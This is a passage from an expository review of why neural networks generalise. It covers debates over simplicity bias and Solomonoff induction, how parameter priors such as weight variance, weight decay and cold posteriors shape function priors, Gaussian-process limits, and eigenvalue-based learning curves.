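Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the argument gets its credibility from an older theory that does not support it. The classical theorems relate the capacity of a class of functions to the gap between training error and true risk, regardless of what the individual functions are like. A class of 100 functions that each need a very long program has the same guarantee as a class of 100 functions with short programs. Conversely, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because a curve with a high enough frequency can split any number of suitably chosen inputs in any way.

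The newer accounts rank individual functions instead, by smoothness, by the size of their weights or by Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to generalisation, and they doubt that a robust one exists, because the ranking depends on the encoding. Any prior can be turned into a code that gives more probable functions shorter descriptions, so every prior favours functions that are simple in some language. In the language that suits the altered network, parity is among the simplest functions. The objection is that calling the bias "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like an application of Occam's razor.

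The classical theory also depends on an assumption about the world. A small gap between training error and true risk means a low true risk only if the class contains a good function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. If the class is small, a high training error reveals that the assumption is false, whereas a network that can fit random labels can have a low training error even when its assumption is false. Classical bounds also cannot guarantee a small gap for such a network when the labels are noisy. If 10% of labels are random errors, no function has a true risk below 10%, so a network that fits every training label has a gap of at least 10% however many examples it is trained on.

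PAC-Bayes bounds seem to provide the missing theorem, since they depend on the prior mass of the functions that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only if those functions are compressible under the prior, so the bounds also rely on an assumption about the learning problem. This is true of any guarantee made before seeing the data. After training, however, one can estimate the prior mass from the training labels instead of assuming it, and the bound then requires only independent sampling and a prior fixed in advance.

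The bounds that Valle Pérez and colleagues computed for their convolutional network imply how many bits it takes to encode the training labels under the network's prior, which shows how well the prior matches the data. Under a uniform prior, encoding the labels takes 10,000 bits for each dataset.

| Dataset | Bits needed under the network's prior | Saving over a uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
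| MNIST | about 2,060 | 79% |
| Fashion-MNIST | about 2,760 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 9,550 | under 5% |

Fewer than one in 2⁷⁹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings could have as much prior mass as the MNIST labels, so the match between prior and data is not a coincidence. For CIFAR-10, the saving is too small to explain much of the network's success. These figures measure the match directly, so they don't depend on a definition of simplicity. They don't explain why the labels that people give to pictures have so much mass under this prior, though simplicity is one proposed explanation.

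### Where the match could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the second premise, without endorsing any of them. One is to claim that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of induction that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find this too strong to accept at such a general level. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but the argument would then be circular, because the world's simplicity was supposed to explain that success.

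Alternatively, people may make the data simple when they decide what to collect and how to classify it. Image classifiers receive raw colour values, so nobody puts the patterns in by hand, but the collection process may leave patterns that a machine can find by trying very many candidates. This explanation is less plausible for text from the internet, which developers mostly just gather.

The third way is to give up on a general principle and study one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 that natural images have particular statistical properties, including power-law scaling and correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting them. On this account, "simplicity" may not be the right word for these properties. Work by Teney and colleagues, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also cite, supports this approach. Teney and colleagues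 found that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue for a broader match in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They tested the premise about the learner on language models, and found that even models with random weights are more likely to generate sequences of low complexity. They tested the premise about the world by using networks designed for images to compress datasets from unrelated domains. Compression is strong evidence for this second premise, because fewer than one labelling in 2ᵏ⁻¹ has a code at least k bits shorter than a plain list of its labels.

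This does not contradict the results of Teney and colleagues. A prior compresses a dataset if it does better than a uniform prior, and a different prior may do better still. The evidence also comes from datasets that researchers thought worth collecting, usually because they expected the inputs to predict the labels, so it supports the second premise for problems of that kind.

### Past success as a justification

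Even a long record of success cannot justify a bias towards simple functions without a prior assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the no-free-lunch counting argument to whole problems instead of single inputs. Suppose there are ten lamps, each wired to its own three switches, and someone has tried every setting of the first nine. Each of those nine is on exactly when its first switch is on. All 256 functions from switch settings to on or off are still possible for the tenth lamp, and the data don't favour any of them unless the learner already had a prior that connects the lamps.

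Evolution has the same problem. In a toy model, Ebtekar and colleagues imagine creatures that each compute a fixed function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures receive one number as input, and only those that return the same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors return the correct outputs for those three. If the original population contained every function equally often, only one in 19 of the survivors will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same proportion as on the first. Selection improves predictions on new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

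They direct this argument at Goldblum and colleagues, whose case rests on empirical success, and add that low complexity must be relative to some language. They agree that real datasets and networks share structure, but dispute that this can be the ultimate reason for a preference.

They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility, so that a learner should compete with the predictors that someone in its position could use. How accessible something is depends on the information already at hand. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. A predictor that contains next year's sporting results would be excellent, but nobody can write it today, so a learner shouldn't be faulted for doing worse than it.

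### A bound relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues make this precise with a version of Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A universal computer, which can run any program, receives random bits as its program. M(x) is the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. A given 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, so sequences with short programs are more probable. The predicted probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

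In the relativised version, the computer can also read a store of background information, q, which might hold a copy of the whole internet. The resulting mixture is M_q. A program that would be very long without q can be short if it only has to fetch its parts from q.

Let p be the complete code of any rival predictor. The theorem bounds how much worse M_q can do in total log loss on any sequence x:

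loss of M_q − loss of the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant

I_q(p : x) is the number of bits that M_q would save on x if the store also contained p, the rival's code. The proof uses the mixture bound. With p in the store, a short program could run the rival, so the mixture's loss would exceed the rival's by at most a constant that depends only on the reference computer. Without p, the loss is higher by I_q(p : x), by definition.

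For example, x could be the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses. A rival with all the results in its code loses nothing, while M_q loses about 1,000 bits, which is about as much information as the rival's code contains about the tosses. If the rival's code instead contains a million random digits unrelated to x, it gains no such advantage. The ordinary mixture bound would allow M_q an extra loss for each of those digits, but the new bound allows almost none.

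By a second theorem, a program of r bits that uses only q and random numbers produces predictors that contain, on average, at most about r bits of information about x beyond what q provides. If human reasoning is itself a computation, engineers therefore cannot design a predictor that does much better than M_q without obtaining new information.

None of this guarantees that M_q predicts well. On the coin tosses, it loses about one bit per toss, as does every predictor without extra information about the outcomes. If a computable process with a description of K bits relative to q generates the data, M_q is expected to lose at most about K bits more than the best possible predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that K may be large, since the learner's knowledge does not limit how complicated its surroundings are. Their theorem therefore gives a reason to use a certain prior without assuming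 that the world is simple. Explaining why a learner with that prior succeeded still requires an assumption about the data.

The theorem also applies only to log loss. If a predictor must output 0 or 1 each time and is scored on its mistakes, an adversary can make it wrong every time, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

### Whether real learners can approximate the ideal

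The same adversary limits every computable predictor. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. A program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step, even though the sequence is computable. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

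Solomonoff induction avoids this only because it is not computable. We can compute better and better approximations to it, but we never know how close they are. Any computable rule for stopping and predicting produces a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that M_q is incomputable and present it as the ideal for unlimited computing power. They leave the trade-off between computing time and data to other work.

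Sterkenburg doubts that such an ideal offers much guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and time limit, so we learn very little from calling a neural network one. The choice of computer matters because the length of the shortest program for a given sequence can differ by any amount depending on the computer. The ideal's main virtue is that it learns every computable pattern in the long run, but this doesn't support Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction learns these patterns because it gives each one some positive weight, and it would still learn them if the weights did not favour short programs.

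Ebtekar and colleagues address the problem of choosing a reference computer by letting q contain every programming language the learner has access to. Switching between languages then takes only a short pointer, so the choice of computer hardly matters. This works for a person with a library and an internet connection, but it is less clear what q should contain for an untrained network, which cannot look anything up. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest common computing operations. They leave open whether networks favour short programs in general and what this would mean for networks trained in practice.

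Both sides reject a language-independent notion of simplicity, and both hold that data alone cannot justify a starting bias. They disagree about whether an ideal predictor that nobody can run helps explain the predictors people use. For neural networks, Sterkenburg currently has the stronger case, because the theorem about M_q applies to a network only if the network's prior is close to M_q, and nobody has shown that it is.

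Mingard and colleagues pointed to a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and networks with a simplicity bias. Sterkenburg calls their measurements interesting and possibly significant, but only a starting point for asking which data this bias suits.

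## What changes when the prior over parameters changes

The same architecture can generalise well or badly depending on the prior over its parameters. Some changes to this prior greatly alter the resulting prior over functions, while others barely affect it.

### Equal variances and shrinking variances

A polynomial of degree J computes f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J, and its parameters are the coefficients. If the coefficients are independent and normal with mean zero, one possible prior gives them all a variance of 1, and another halves the variance with each degree, so the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Wilson uses the second kind of prior, written as a penalty of γʲwⱼ² on the coefficient of degree j with γ above 1, to explain why a polynomial of very high degree need not overfit.

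Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the machine learns that f(1) = 1. At x = 1 the function equals the sum of its coefficients, so their posterior means add up to 1, and each is proportional to that coefficient's prior variance. With equal variances and degree 15, each of the 16 coefficients has a posterior mean of 1/16, and the average curve stays low over most of the range and climbs steeply near x = 1. With shrinking variances, the constant term gets about a half, the linear term a quarter and the quadratic term an eighth, so the average curve rises much more gently.

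The table gives the average prediction at x = 0.5 after this one example, and the marginal likelihood of two exact readings, f(1) = 1 and f(0.5) = 1. The marginal likelihood here is a probability density because the outputs are real numbers.

| Highest degree | Equal variances: prediction at 0.5 | Marginal likelihood | Shrinking variances: prediction at 0.5 | Marginal likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
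| 1 | 0.75 | 0.193 | 0.83 | 0.273 |
| 15 | 0.125 | 0.026 | 0.67 | 0.140 |
| 150 | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.67 | 0.140 |

When all coefficients have the same prior variance, each extra term moves prior mass away from gentle curves. Terms of degree two or more account for 87.5% of the prior variance at x = 1 in a polynomial of degree 15, and 98.7% in one of degree 150. When the variances shrink as the degree of the term rises, those terms account for about 25% in both cases. Raising the degree from 15 to 150 then lets the machine express more functions but hardly changes which functions the prior favours.

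Christopher Bishop argues in his 2006 machine learning textbook that the marginal likelihood favours polynomials of intermediate degree, in line with the usual advice against large models. Wilson calls this "simply an artifact of a bad prior", because Bishop gave every coefficient the same prior variance. Six years before Bishop's book, Rasmussen and Ghahramani built models from sine and cosine waves, using prior variances that shrank with order, and found that the marginal likelihood favoured the higher-order models.

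Wilson also compared a degree-2 polynomial, an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial and a degree-15 polynomial with the growing penalty. He fitted each 100 times to data from three functions of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two on every function and at every training set size. It did as well as the degree-2 polynomial when there were few training points, and as well as the unpenalised degree-15 polynomial when there were many.

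The effect of equal variances depends on the units of x, so they are not a neutral choice. Rescaling inputs from the range −0.71 to 0.71 to the range −1 to 1 multiplies the coefficient of degree j by 0.71ʲ, and so its variance by about 0.5ʲ. The equal-variance prior on the narrow range therefore gives the same machine as the shrinking prior on the wide one. Neither prior is good for every target. If the true function were x¹⁵, a prior concentrated on small values of the fifteenth coefficient would make it harder to learn.

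### Weight decay as a normal prior

Practitioners who never mention a prior often use one in the form of weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) states the correspondence: independent normal weights with mean zero and variance 1/λ amount to weight decay of strength λ. To see this, take the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule for the weights:

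−ln p(θ | D) = −ln p(D | θ) + (λ/2) Σ θᵢ² + constant

The first term on the right is the training loss summed over the examples, and the second is the penalty. Minimising their sum finds the weights with the highest posterior density. Wilson's penalty on polynomials is weight decay with a different strength for each coefficient.

Software usually averages the loss over the N training examples instead of summing it, so the penalty coefficient is λ/N. With a penalty of (0.0005/2) Σ θᵢ² on the average loss and 50,000 images, λ is 25 and the prior standard deviation is 0.2. Doubling the dataset without changing the coefficient halves the prior variance.

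The correspondence holds only for the peak of the posterior density, and the location of that peak depends on the choice of coordinates. Ordinary training also uses a distribution over weights to draw the starting weights for SGD. If that distribution is the parameter prior, the untrained network computes f with probability P(f).

### From order to chaos

The simplicity bias of random networks is weak evidence about generalisation unless the bias can be varied, because some other property of the networks might explain their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues weakened the bias without changing the architecture in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the 2025 journal version of their earlier preprint. They again used the functions of seven switches, with a network of ten hidden layers of 40 units. Each unit applies tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.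 The weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σw² divided by the width of the layer, and the researchers varied σw from 1 to 8.

Suppose two settings of the switches differ in one position. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so each layer multiplies the typical difference between the two signals by at most σw. In the ordered regime, where σw is below 1, the difference shrinks from layer to layer, and in a deep network the signals from all inputs become nearly the same. In the chaotic regime, where σw is well above 1, small differences grow until the range of tanh limits them, and the outputs for neighbouring inputs become nearly unrelated. Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in their *Supplementary Information* that the border is at σw = 1 for networks without offsets. They also show that with infinite width, infinite depth and ever larger σw, the outputs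 for different inputs become independent. The function prior is then uniform, so the network cannot learn anything.

The real networks were far from that extreme. Even at σw = 8, the researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. They trained networks initialised with σw = 1 and σw = 8 until each fitted 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. The σw = 8 networks made far more mistakes than the σw = 1 networks on simple targets, and both did badly on very complex ones.

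Networks with σw = 1 also most often learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σw = 8 typically learned more complex ones, as measured by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which reaches about 180 for these functions. In one test with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, all the solutions from σw = 1 had complexities below about 70, and all those from σw = 8 were above that.

### Why a preference of 10²⁵ to one is too weak

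A preference this strong fails because there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, so complex functions can together hold nearly all the prior mass even if each is very improbable. Mingard and colleagues express the condition using a prior proportional to 2^(−αK). If α = 1, the falling probability of each function cancels the growing number of functions, and every level of complexity gets the same total mass. If α is below 1, the number of functions grows faster than their individual probabilities fall, so higher levels of complexity get more total mass.

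In an idealised case, there are exactly 2ᴷ functions at each complexity level K from 0 to 127, for a total of 2¹²⁸ − 1. The last column gives the mixture bound on the total log loss when the target has complexity 20.

| α | Simplest function compared with one of the most complex | Prior mass in the ten most complex levels | Bound on total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 × 10³⁸ times as probable | 8% | 27 bits |
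| 0.8 | 4 × 10³⁰ times as probable | 75% | 44 bits |
| 0.5 | 10¹⁹ times as probable | 97% | 75 bits |
| 0 | equally probable | 99.9% | 128 bits |

With α = 0.8, the machine is still very strongly biased towards simple functions, but three quarters of its prior mass is on functions that are close to random. It may need many more examples before the target has more posterior mass than these near-random functions.

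The measured priors follow this pattern. At σw = 1, the total mass was nearly the same at every level of complexity, so the bias towards simple functions roughly cancelled the growth in the number of functions. At σw = 8, most of the mass was on complex functions. The researchers could not make the bias much stronger than usual, so the experiment compares the usual strength only with weaker ones. They expect too strong a bias would also do harm, by making complex functions hard to find.

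### Predicting what trained networks learn

If the function prior explains these results, it should predict which functions the networks learn. Mingard and colleagues made such a prediction from two separately measured quantities. The first is P(K), the total prior mass at complexity K, which they estimated from 100 million random draws of the weights. The second is how well functions of that complexity can fit the data. For each K, the researchers looked for the five functions closest to the target and averaged (1 − ε)ᵐ over them, the probability that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. The prediction is then

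posterior mass at K ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)ᵐ

The first factor depends on the network and its weight distribution but not on the data. The second is the same for every network. It depends on the target and the number of examples, m, and peaks near the target's complexity, more sharply as m grows. Using five functions to represent all those of the same complexity is crude, and the researchers defend the step by its results. Using one function or 50 instead made little difference.

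They compared the predictions with 1,000 trained networks for each case, on targets with complexities of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5. The KL divergence between predicted and observed complexities averaged 0.27 for one value of σw and 0.28 for the other. The divergence between the trained networks with σw = 1 and those with σw = 8 averaged 2.26, so the prediction errors were small compared with the effect of changing the prior. The calculation also worked with other targets, from simple to nearly random.

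The agreement is not exact. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, one referee asked for a statistical test showing no significant difference between the predicted and observed distributions. Mingard and colleagues then reported tests showing that their means almost certainly differed in all but two cases. With 1,000 networks in each case, a test can detect quite small differences, so the calculation can fail the test and still be a good approximation.

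Another referee called the setting "extremely unrealistic", because nobody uses a network of this shape on seven binary inputs. The researchers replied that physicists learn about magnetism from similarly simplified models, and that a Gaussian process, used in place of an infinitely wide network, gave very similar posteriors. They also trained networks on functions of 128 binary inputs. A function of only the first input was easy to learn with σw at 1 or 2, and networks with larger σw began to learn it when they had enough data.

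The evidence is weaker for images, because the researchers could not calculate how well the functions at each level of complexity fit the images and so had no predicted posterior to test. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs generalised worse as σw and the number of layers increased, and on MNIST the function prior also shifted towards complex functions. When the researchers corrupted the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the lower σw shrank, as it had with the switches.

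Some smaller experiments separate a function's prior probability from its simplicity. One used a function of five switches that is 1 when the last two switches match. It has low Lempel–Ziv complexity but never appeared in 100 million random draws. With 16 training examples, networks with σw = 1 did not learn it well, and they did worse than guessing on the parity of all five switches. With seven switches and 100 examples, they learned both kinds of function. So a function's prior probability was a better guide than its Lempel–Ziv complexity to how easily the network would learn it.

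### Where the weight distribution hardly matters

In a ReLU network without offsets, as in the perceptron, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes a label, so σw has no effect on P(f). Mingard and colleagues measured the prior for ReLU networks with offsets and found that P(f) barely changed with σw. Valle Pérez and colleagues had also found little difference between normally and uniformly distributed weights.

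The shape of the distribution over weights matters little, because each unit beyond the first hidden layer adds up signals from dozens of units, and a sum of many independent contributions is close to normal even when the individual weights are not. The distribution therefore affects the sum mostly through its variance, which hardly matters in ReLU networks either. This argument does not cover weights that depend on one another, or distributions so heavy-tailed that a few large weights dominate the sum.

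Changing σw within the ordered regime also has little effect on tanh networks. Mingard and colleagues lowered σw from 1 to 0.5, to 0.1 and to almost zero, where tanh is nearly linear and the network can express no more than a perceptron can. This slightly weakened the bias towards simple functions but had no appreciable effect on generalisation. Increasing σw from 1 to 8 had a large effect because it moved the network into the chaotic regime.

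The claim that σw is irrelevant for ReLU networks did not hold when the researchers trained them with squared error instead of the usual classification loss. A larger σw then led to worse generalisation, although P(f) was unchanged. Squared error pulls the outputs towards −1 and +1, so the data constrain the size of the outputs as well as their signs. The relevant prior is then the one over real-valued outputs, which depends on σw. Whether two parameter priors are equivalent therefore depends on the likelihood as well as the map.

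### Cold posteriors

Insensitivity to the weight distribution does not mean that the standard normal prior is a good one. The best-known evidence against it is the cold-posterior effect, which Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020. *Priors Matter* (2025) describes it as follows. Take the posterior density over the weights and raise it to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T)

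Cooling the posterior, which means setting its temperature T below 1, concentrates it on its most probable regions and sometimes improves the predictions of Bayesian neural networks. If the prior and the likelihood were both right, exact Bayesian updating at T = 1 would give the best predictions on average, so an improvement from cooling suggests that something in the model or the calculation is wrong.

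For a normal prior, cooling is equivalent to counting every example 1/T times and multiplying the prior variance by T. At T = 0.1, each example counts ten times and the prior variance is a tenth of its original value. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates at its peak, which is the target of ordinary training with weight decay. Cooling changes the effective prior and likelihood together, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them was wrong. In a ReLU network without offsets, if the likelihood only records whether the labels match, cooling has no effect on the predictions, because counting the examples more times doesn't change which functions fit them perfectly, and reducing the prior variance doesn't change P(f).

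Researchers have attributed the effect to the prior, the likelihood and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or mirrored ones. Augmentation makes it unclear how many independent examples there are, and counting too few makes the ordinary posterior too wide. A likelihood that assumes noisier labels than the dataset has can also make it too wide. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Marek and colleagues (2024) attributed the effect to misspecified models that underfit the data or overestimate label noise. It also cites work from 2022 in which the effect depended on the architecture and persisted in some models without augmentation.

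*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for wider use of sampling methods in Bayesian deep learning, attributes much of the cold posterior effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood in classification, rather than to a flawed posterior. *Priors Matter* cites a proof that the temperature does not affect predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. It points out that reinforcement learning starts with very little data, so a poor prior could still harm performance there.

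As of 2026, the cold-posterior effect has no single accepted cause. Because cooling can also compensate for faults in the likelihood, the effect is now weak evidence that normal priors on weights are bad.

### Heavier tails and correlated weights

A more direct objection is that trained weights do not look like independent draws from a normal distribution. Fortuin and colleagues found that fully connected networks had heavy-tailed weights, with more very large values than a normal distribution would produce, and that neighbouring weights in convolutional networks were correlated. Priors with these properties improved performance on several image datasets. They reduced the cold-posterior effect in fully connected networks but slightly increased it in residual networks, which suggests that a better prior does not always weaken the effect.

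*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* continues this line of work with scale mixtures, in which each weight is normal but the width of its distribution is itself random, so most weights are small and a few are large. The product θ₂θ₃ in the straight-line example is a scale mixture, since it is a normal number multiplied by a random width. A heavy-tailed prior on one parameter can therefore give the same prior over functions as a normal prior combined with a map that multiplies parameters.

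Choosing a prior by looking at trained weights has a drawback, because those weights depend on both the data and the training method. It also doesn't show what the new prior implies about functions.

### Priors stated directly over functions

*laplax* (2025), which describes a software library for approximate Bayesian inference, concludes that formulating a good prior over uninterpretable weights is virtually impossible. The library therefore offers a method by Cinquin and colleagues that lets the user specify a Gaussian process prior over the network's outputs. A scientist who knows that a quantity repeats every 24 hours can encode this directly in the Gaussian process, whereas no one knows which distribution over weights would express it.

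A network has infinitely many possible inputs, so these methods work with a finite set of them, called a measurement set. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) defines the prior by the joint distribution of the function's values at any such set. Suppose the set has two points, and the prior makes the values there jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Outputs of 1 and 1 then have about 13,000 times the prior density of outputs of 1 and −1. Training with this prior therefore adds about 9.5 more to the loss for the second pair than for the first, whatever weights produced the outputs.

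Recent applications use such priors where data are scarce and something is known about the answer. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that ensembles with priors on weights are particularly sensitive to their settings. It therefore trains a separate network in advance to imitate random functions from a chosen process, and adds that network's output to the main model's. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) puts a smoothness prior on a network that predicts how ships move. The measurement points should cover typical ship positions and speeds, and one option is to place more of them near turns and slowdowns, where the smoothness prior is most informative.

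The ship model also has an ordinary prior on its weights, so its effective prior combines that prior with the function-space penalty. The penalty has no direct effect away from the measurement points. The network's predictions there still depend on the weights and on the architecture that turns them into a function.

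## What changes when the architecture changes

A designer can change the parameter-function map by choosing another architecture, while keeping the weights independent and normally distributed. Researchers can calculate the resulting function prior for very wide networks, but for most networks they can only sample from it.

### The Gaussian-process limit

Radford Neal derived the simplest case in 1994. A network with one hidden layer adds up contributions from N hidden units. If the weights are independent and identically distributed, so are the contributions. If the variance of the outgoing weights is also inversely proportional to N, the output at any input approaches a normal distribution as N grows, by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal for the same reason, and a random function with this property is a Gaussian process.

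The average output over random weights is zero, so the process depends only on its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′. If K(x, x′) is large, random networks tend to give x and x′ similar outputs, so the label at one is evidence about the label at the other.

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The kernel of each layer follows from the kernel of the layer before:

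K_next(x, x′) = σb² + σw² × average of φ(u)φ(u′)

Here φ is the activation function, σw² and σb² set the variances of the weights and offsets, and u and u′ are jointly normal with the previous layer's covariances. The function prior of a fully connected network therefore depends only on the activation function, the number of layers and the two variances.

For ReLUs, the average has an exact formula. With no offsets and σw² = 2, two inputs whose correlation is cos θ at one layer have a correlation of [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π at the next. For two inputs of equal length at right angles, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. If the machine learns, without noise, that the output at the first input is 1, its average prediction at the second equals the correlation after the last hidden layer. Greater depth therefore strengthens the prior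 assumption that different inputs have similar outputs, which is consistent with the dominance of constant functions in very deep random networks.

Exact Bayesian prediction with a Gaussian process needs only matrix algebra. Lee and colleagues compared it with fully connected networks trained by a variant of SGD on squared error. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best ReLU Gaussian process had a test accuracy of 55.7% and the best trained ReLU network 53.1%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 36.1% and 32.3%. On MNIST, the two methods were always within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The trained networks came closer to the Gaussian process as they became wider. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that finite networks from the literature may be very close to the Gaussian process limit.

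### Eigenvalues and learning curves

We can split a kernel into separate patterns, or modes:

K(x, x′) = Σ sᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

In this formula, φᵢ is mode i, not the activation function, and sᵢ is the mode's eigenvalue. The modes are uncorrelated over the input distribution, and each has a mean square of 1. A random function from the process is a sum of the modes with independent normal coefficients, and sᵢ is the prior variance of the coefficient on mode i. The eigenvalues therefore play the same role as the prior variances of a polynomial's coefficients.

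Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, used the eigenvalues to predict how well kernel ridge regression generalises. This method makes the same predictions as the posterior average of a Gaussian process, and its ridge penalty δ equals the variance of the assumed noise. Suppose that the target is mode i. The learned fraction Lᵢ is the average over inputs of the target multiplied by the prediction. It is 0 before any data arrive and 1 when the machine has learned the mode completely. For n examples,

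Lᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ), where κ solves n = Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

The first formula also applies to a single noisy reading of a quantity with prior variance sᵢ, where the noise has variance κ. As n grows, κ falls, so the machine learns modes with large eigenvalues first.

When there is no ridge penalty, the learned fractions add up to n. Simon and colleagues proved this conservation law exactly for every kernel and every complete set of orthogonal functions, although the formula for each Lᵢ is an approximation. The law holds because the prediction is a projection of the target onto an n-dimensional space, and the learned fractions add up to the number of dimensions. A new architecture can therefore raise the learned fraction of some modes only by lowering that of others.

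For example, suppose a kernel has 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 990 modes of eigenvalue 0.001, and there is no noise. With 20 examples, κ is about 0.09. The machine learns 92% of each large mode and 1.1% of each small one, so the large modes account for 9.2 of the 20 units and the small modes for the other 10.8. If all 1,000 modes had the same eigenvalue, it would learn 2% of each.

The table shows results for the uneven kernel as the amount of data grows. The last two columns give the predicted mean squared error on fresh inputs, which is n(1 − Lᵢ)²/(n − Σ Lⱼ²). Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

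| Examples | Large mode learned | Small mode learned | Error if the target is a large mode | Error if the target is a small mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 43% | 0.07% | 0.52 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.3% | 0.16 | 2.14 |
| 20 | 92% | 1.1% | 0.012 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 99% | 9.1% | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 49% | 0.000002 | 0.52 |

If the target is a small mode, the machine does no better with up to 100 examples than a constant guess of zero, because it fits the examples with a combination of large modes instead. With equal eigenvalues and 20 examples, the error is 0.98 for every mode. The uneven kernel is therefore much better than the equal one for ten possible targets and worse for the other 990.

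Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with trained networks that had four hidden ReLU layers of 500 units. The predictions matched well on three artificial input spaces and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one of these tests, the predictions still matched for networks only 20 units wide.

### What fully connected networks learn first

For a fully connected network whose switches take the values −1 and 1, the modes are the parity functions of all subsets of the switches, including the empty subset, whose parity is the constant function. The prior treats all switches alike, so subsets of the same size have the same eigenvalue. The table applies the ReLU formula to seven switches and two hidden layers, again without offsets and with σw² = 2.

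| Switches in the parity | Number of such functions | Share of prior variance for each | Share together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 7 | 4.5% | 31% |
| 2 | 21 | 0.63% | 13% |
| 3 | 35 | 0.068% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 35 | 0.032% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 21 | 0.010% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 7 | 0.012% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.005% |

If the prior weighted all 128 modes equally, each would get 0.78%. The parity of all seven switches gets less than a hundredth of that, which is consistent with how rarely it appears among randomly drawn networks.

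No choice of depth or activation function removes this difficulty. Simon and colleagues considered an odd number d of switches and any kernel that a fully connected network can produce. At least 2^(d−1) modes have eigenvalues no smaller than that of the full parity, so by the conservation law, the parity's learned fraction after n examples is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 switches, getting the mean squared error below 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs.

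### Locality and weight sharing

In a convolutional network, unlike a fully connected one, each hidden unit receives only a small window of the input (locality), and units at different positions use the same weights (weight sharing). Many convolutional networks also average over positions before the output, a form of pooling.

Suppose 20 switches form a ring, and each unit in a convolutional network's single hidden layer sees a window of three neighbouring switches. The output is then a sum of functions that each depend on one window. Only 81 parity functions fit inside a window: the constant, 20 single switches, 40 pairs and 20 triples. A fully connected network may have to divide its learned fractions among as many as 2²⁰ parity functions, or about a million. If the convolutional network also averages over positions, rotating the ring never changes its output, and only five modes remain.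 Five suitable examples could then determine a noiseless target. However, the prior gives no mass to functions that compare switches on opposite sides of the ring. Representing those functions would require more layers or wider windows.

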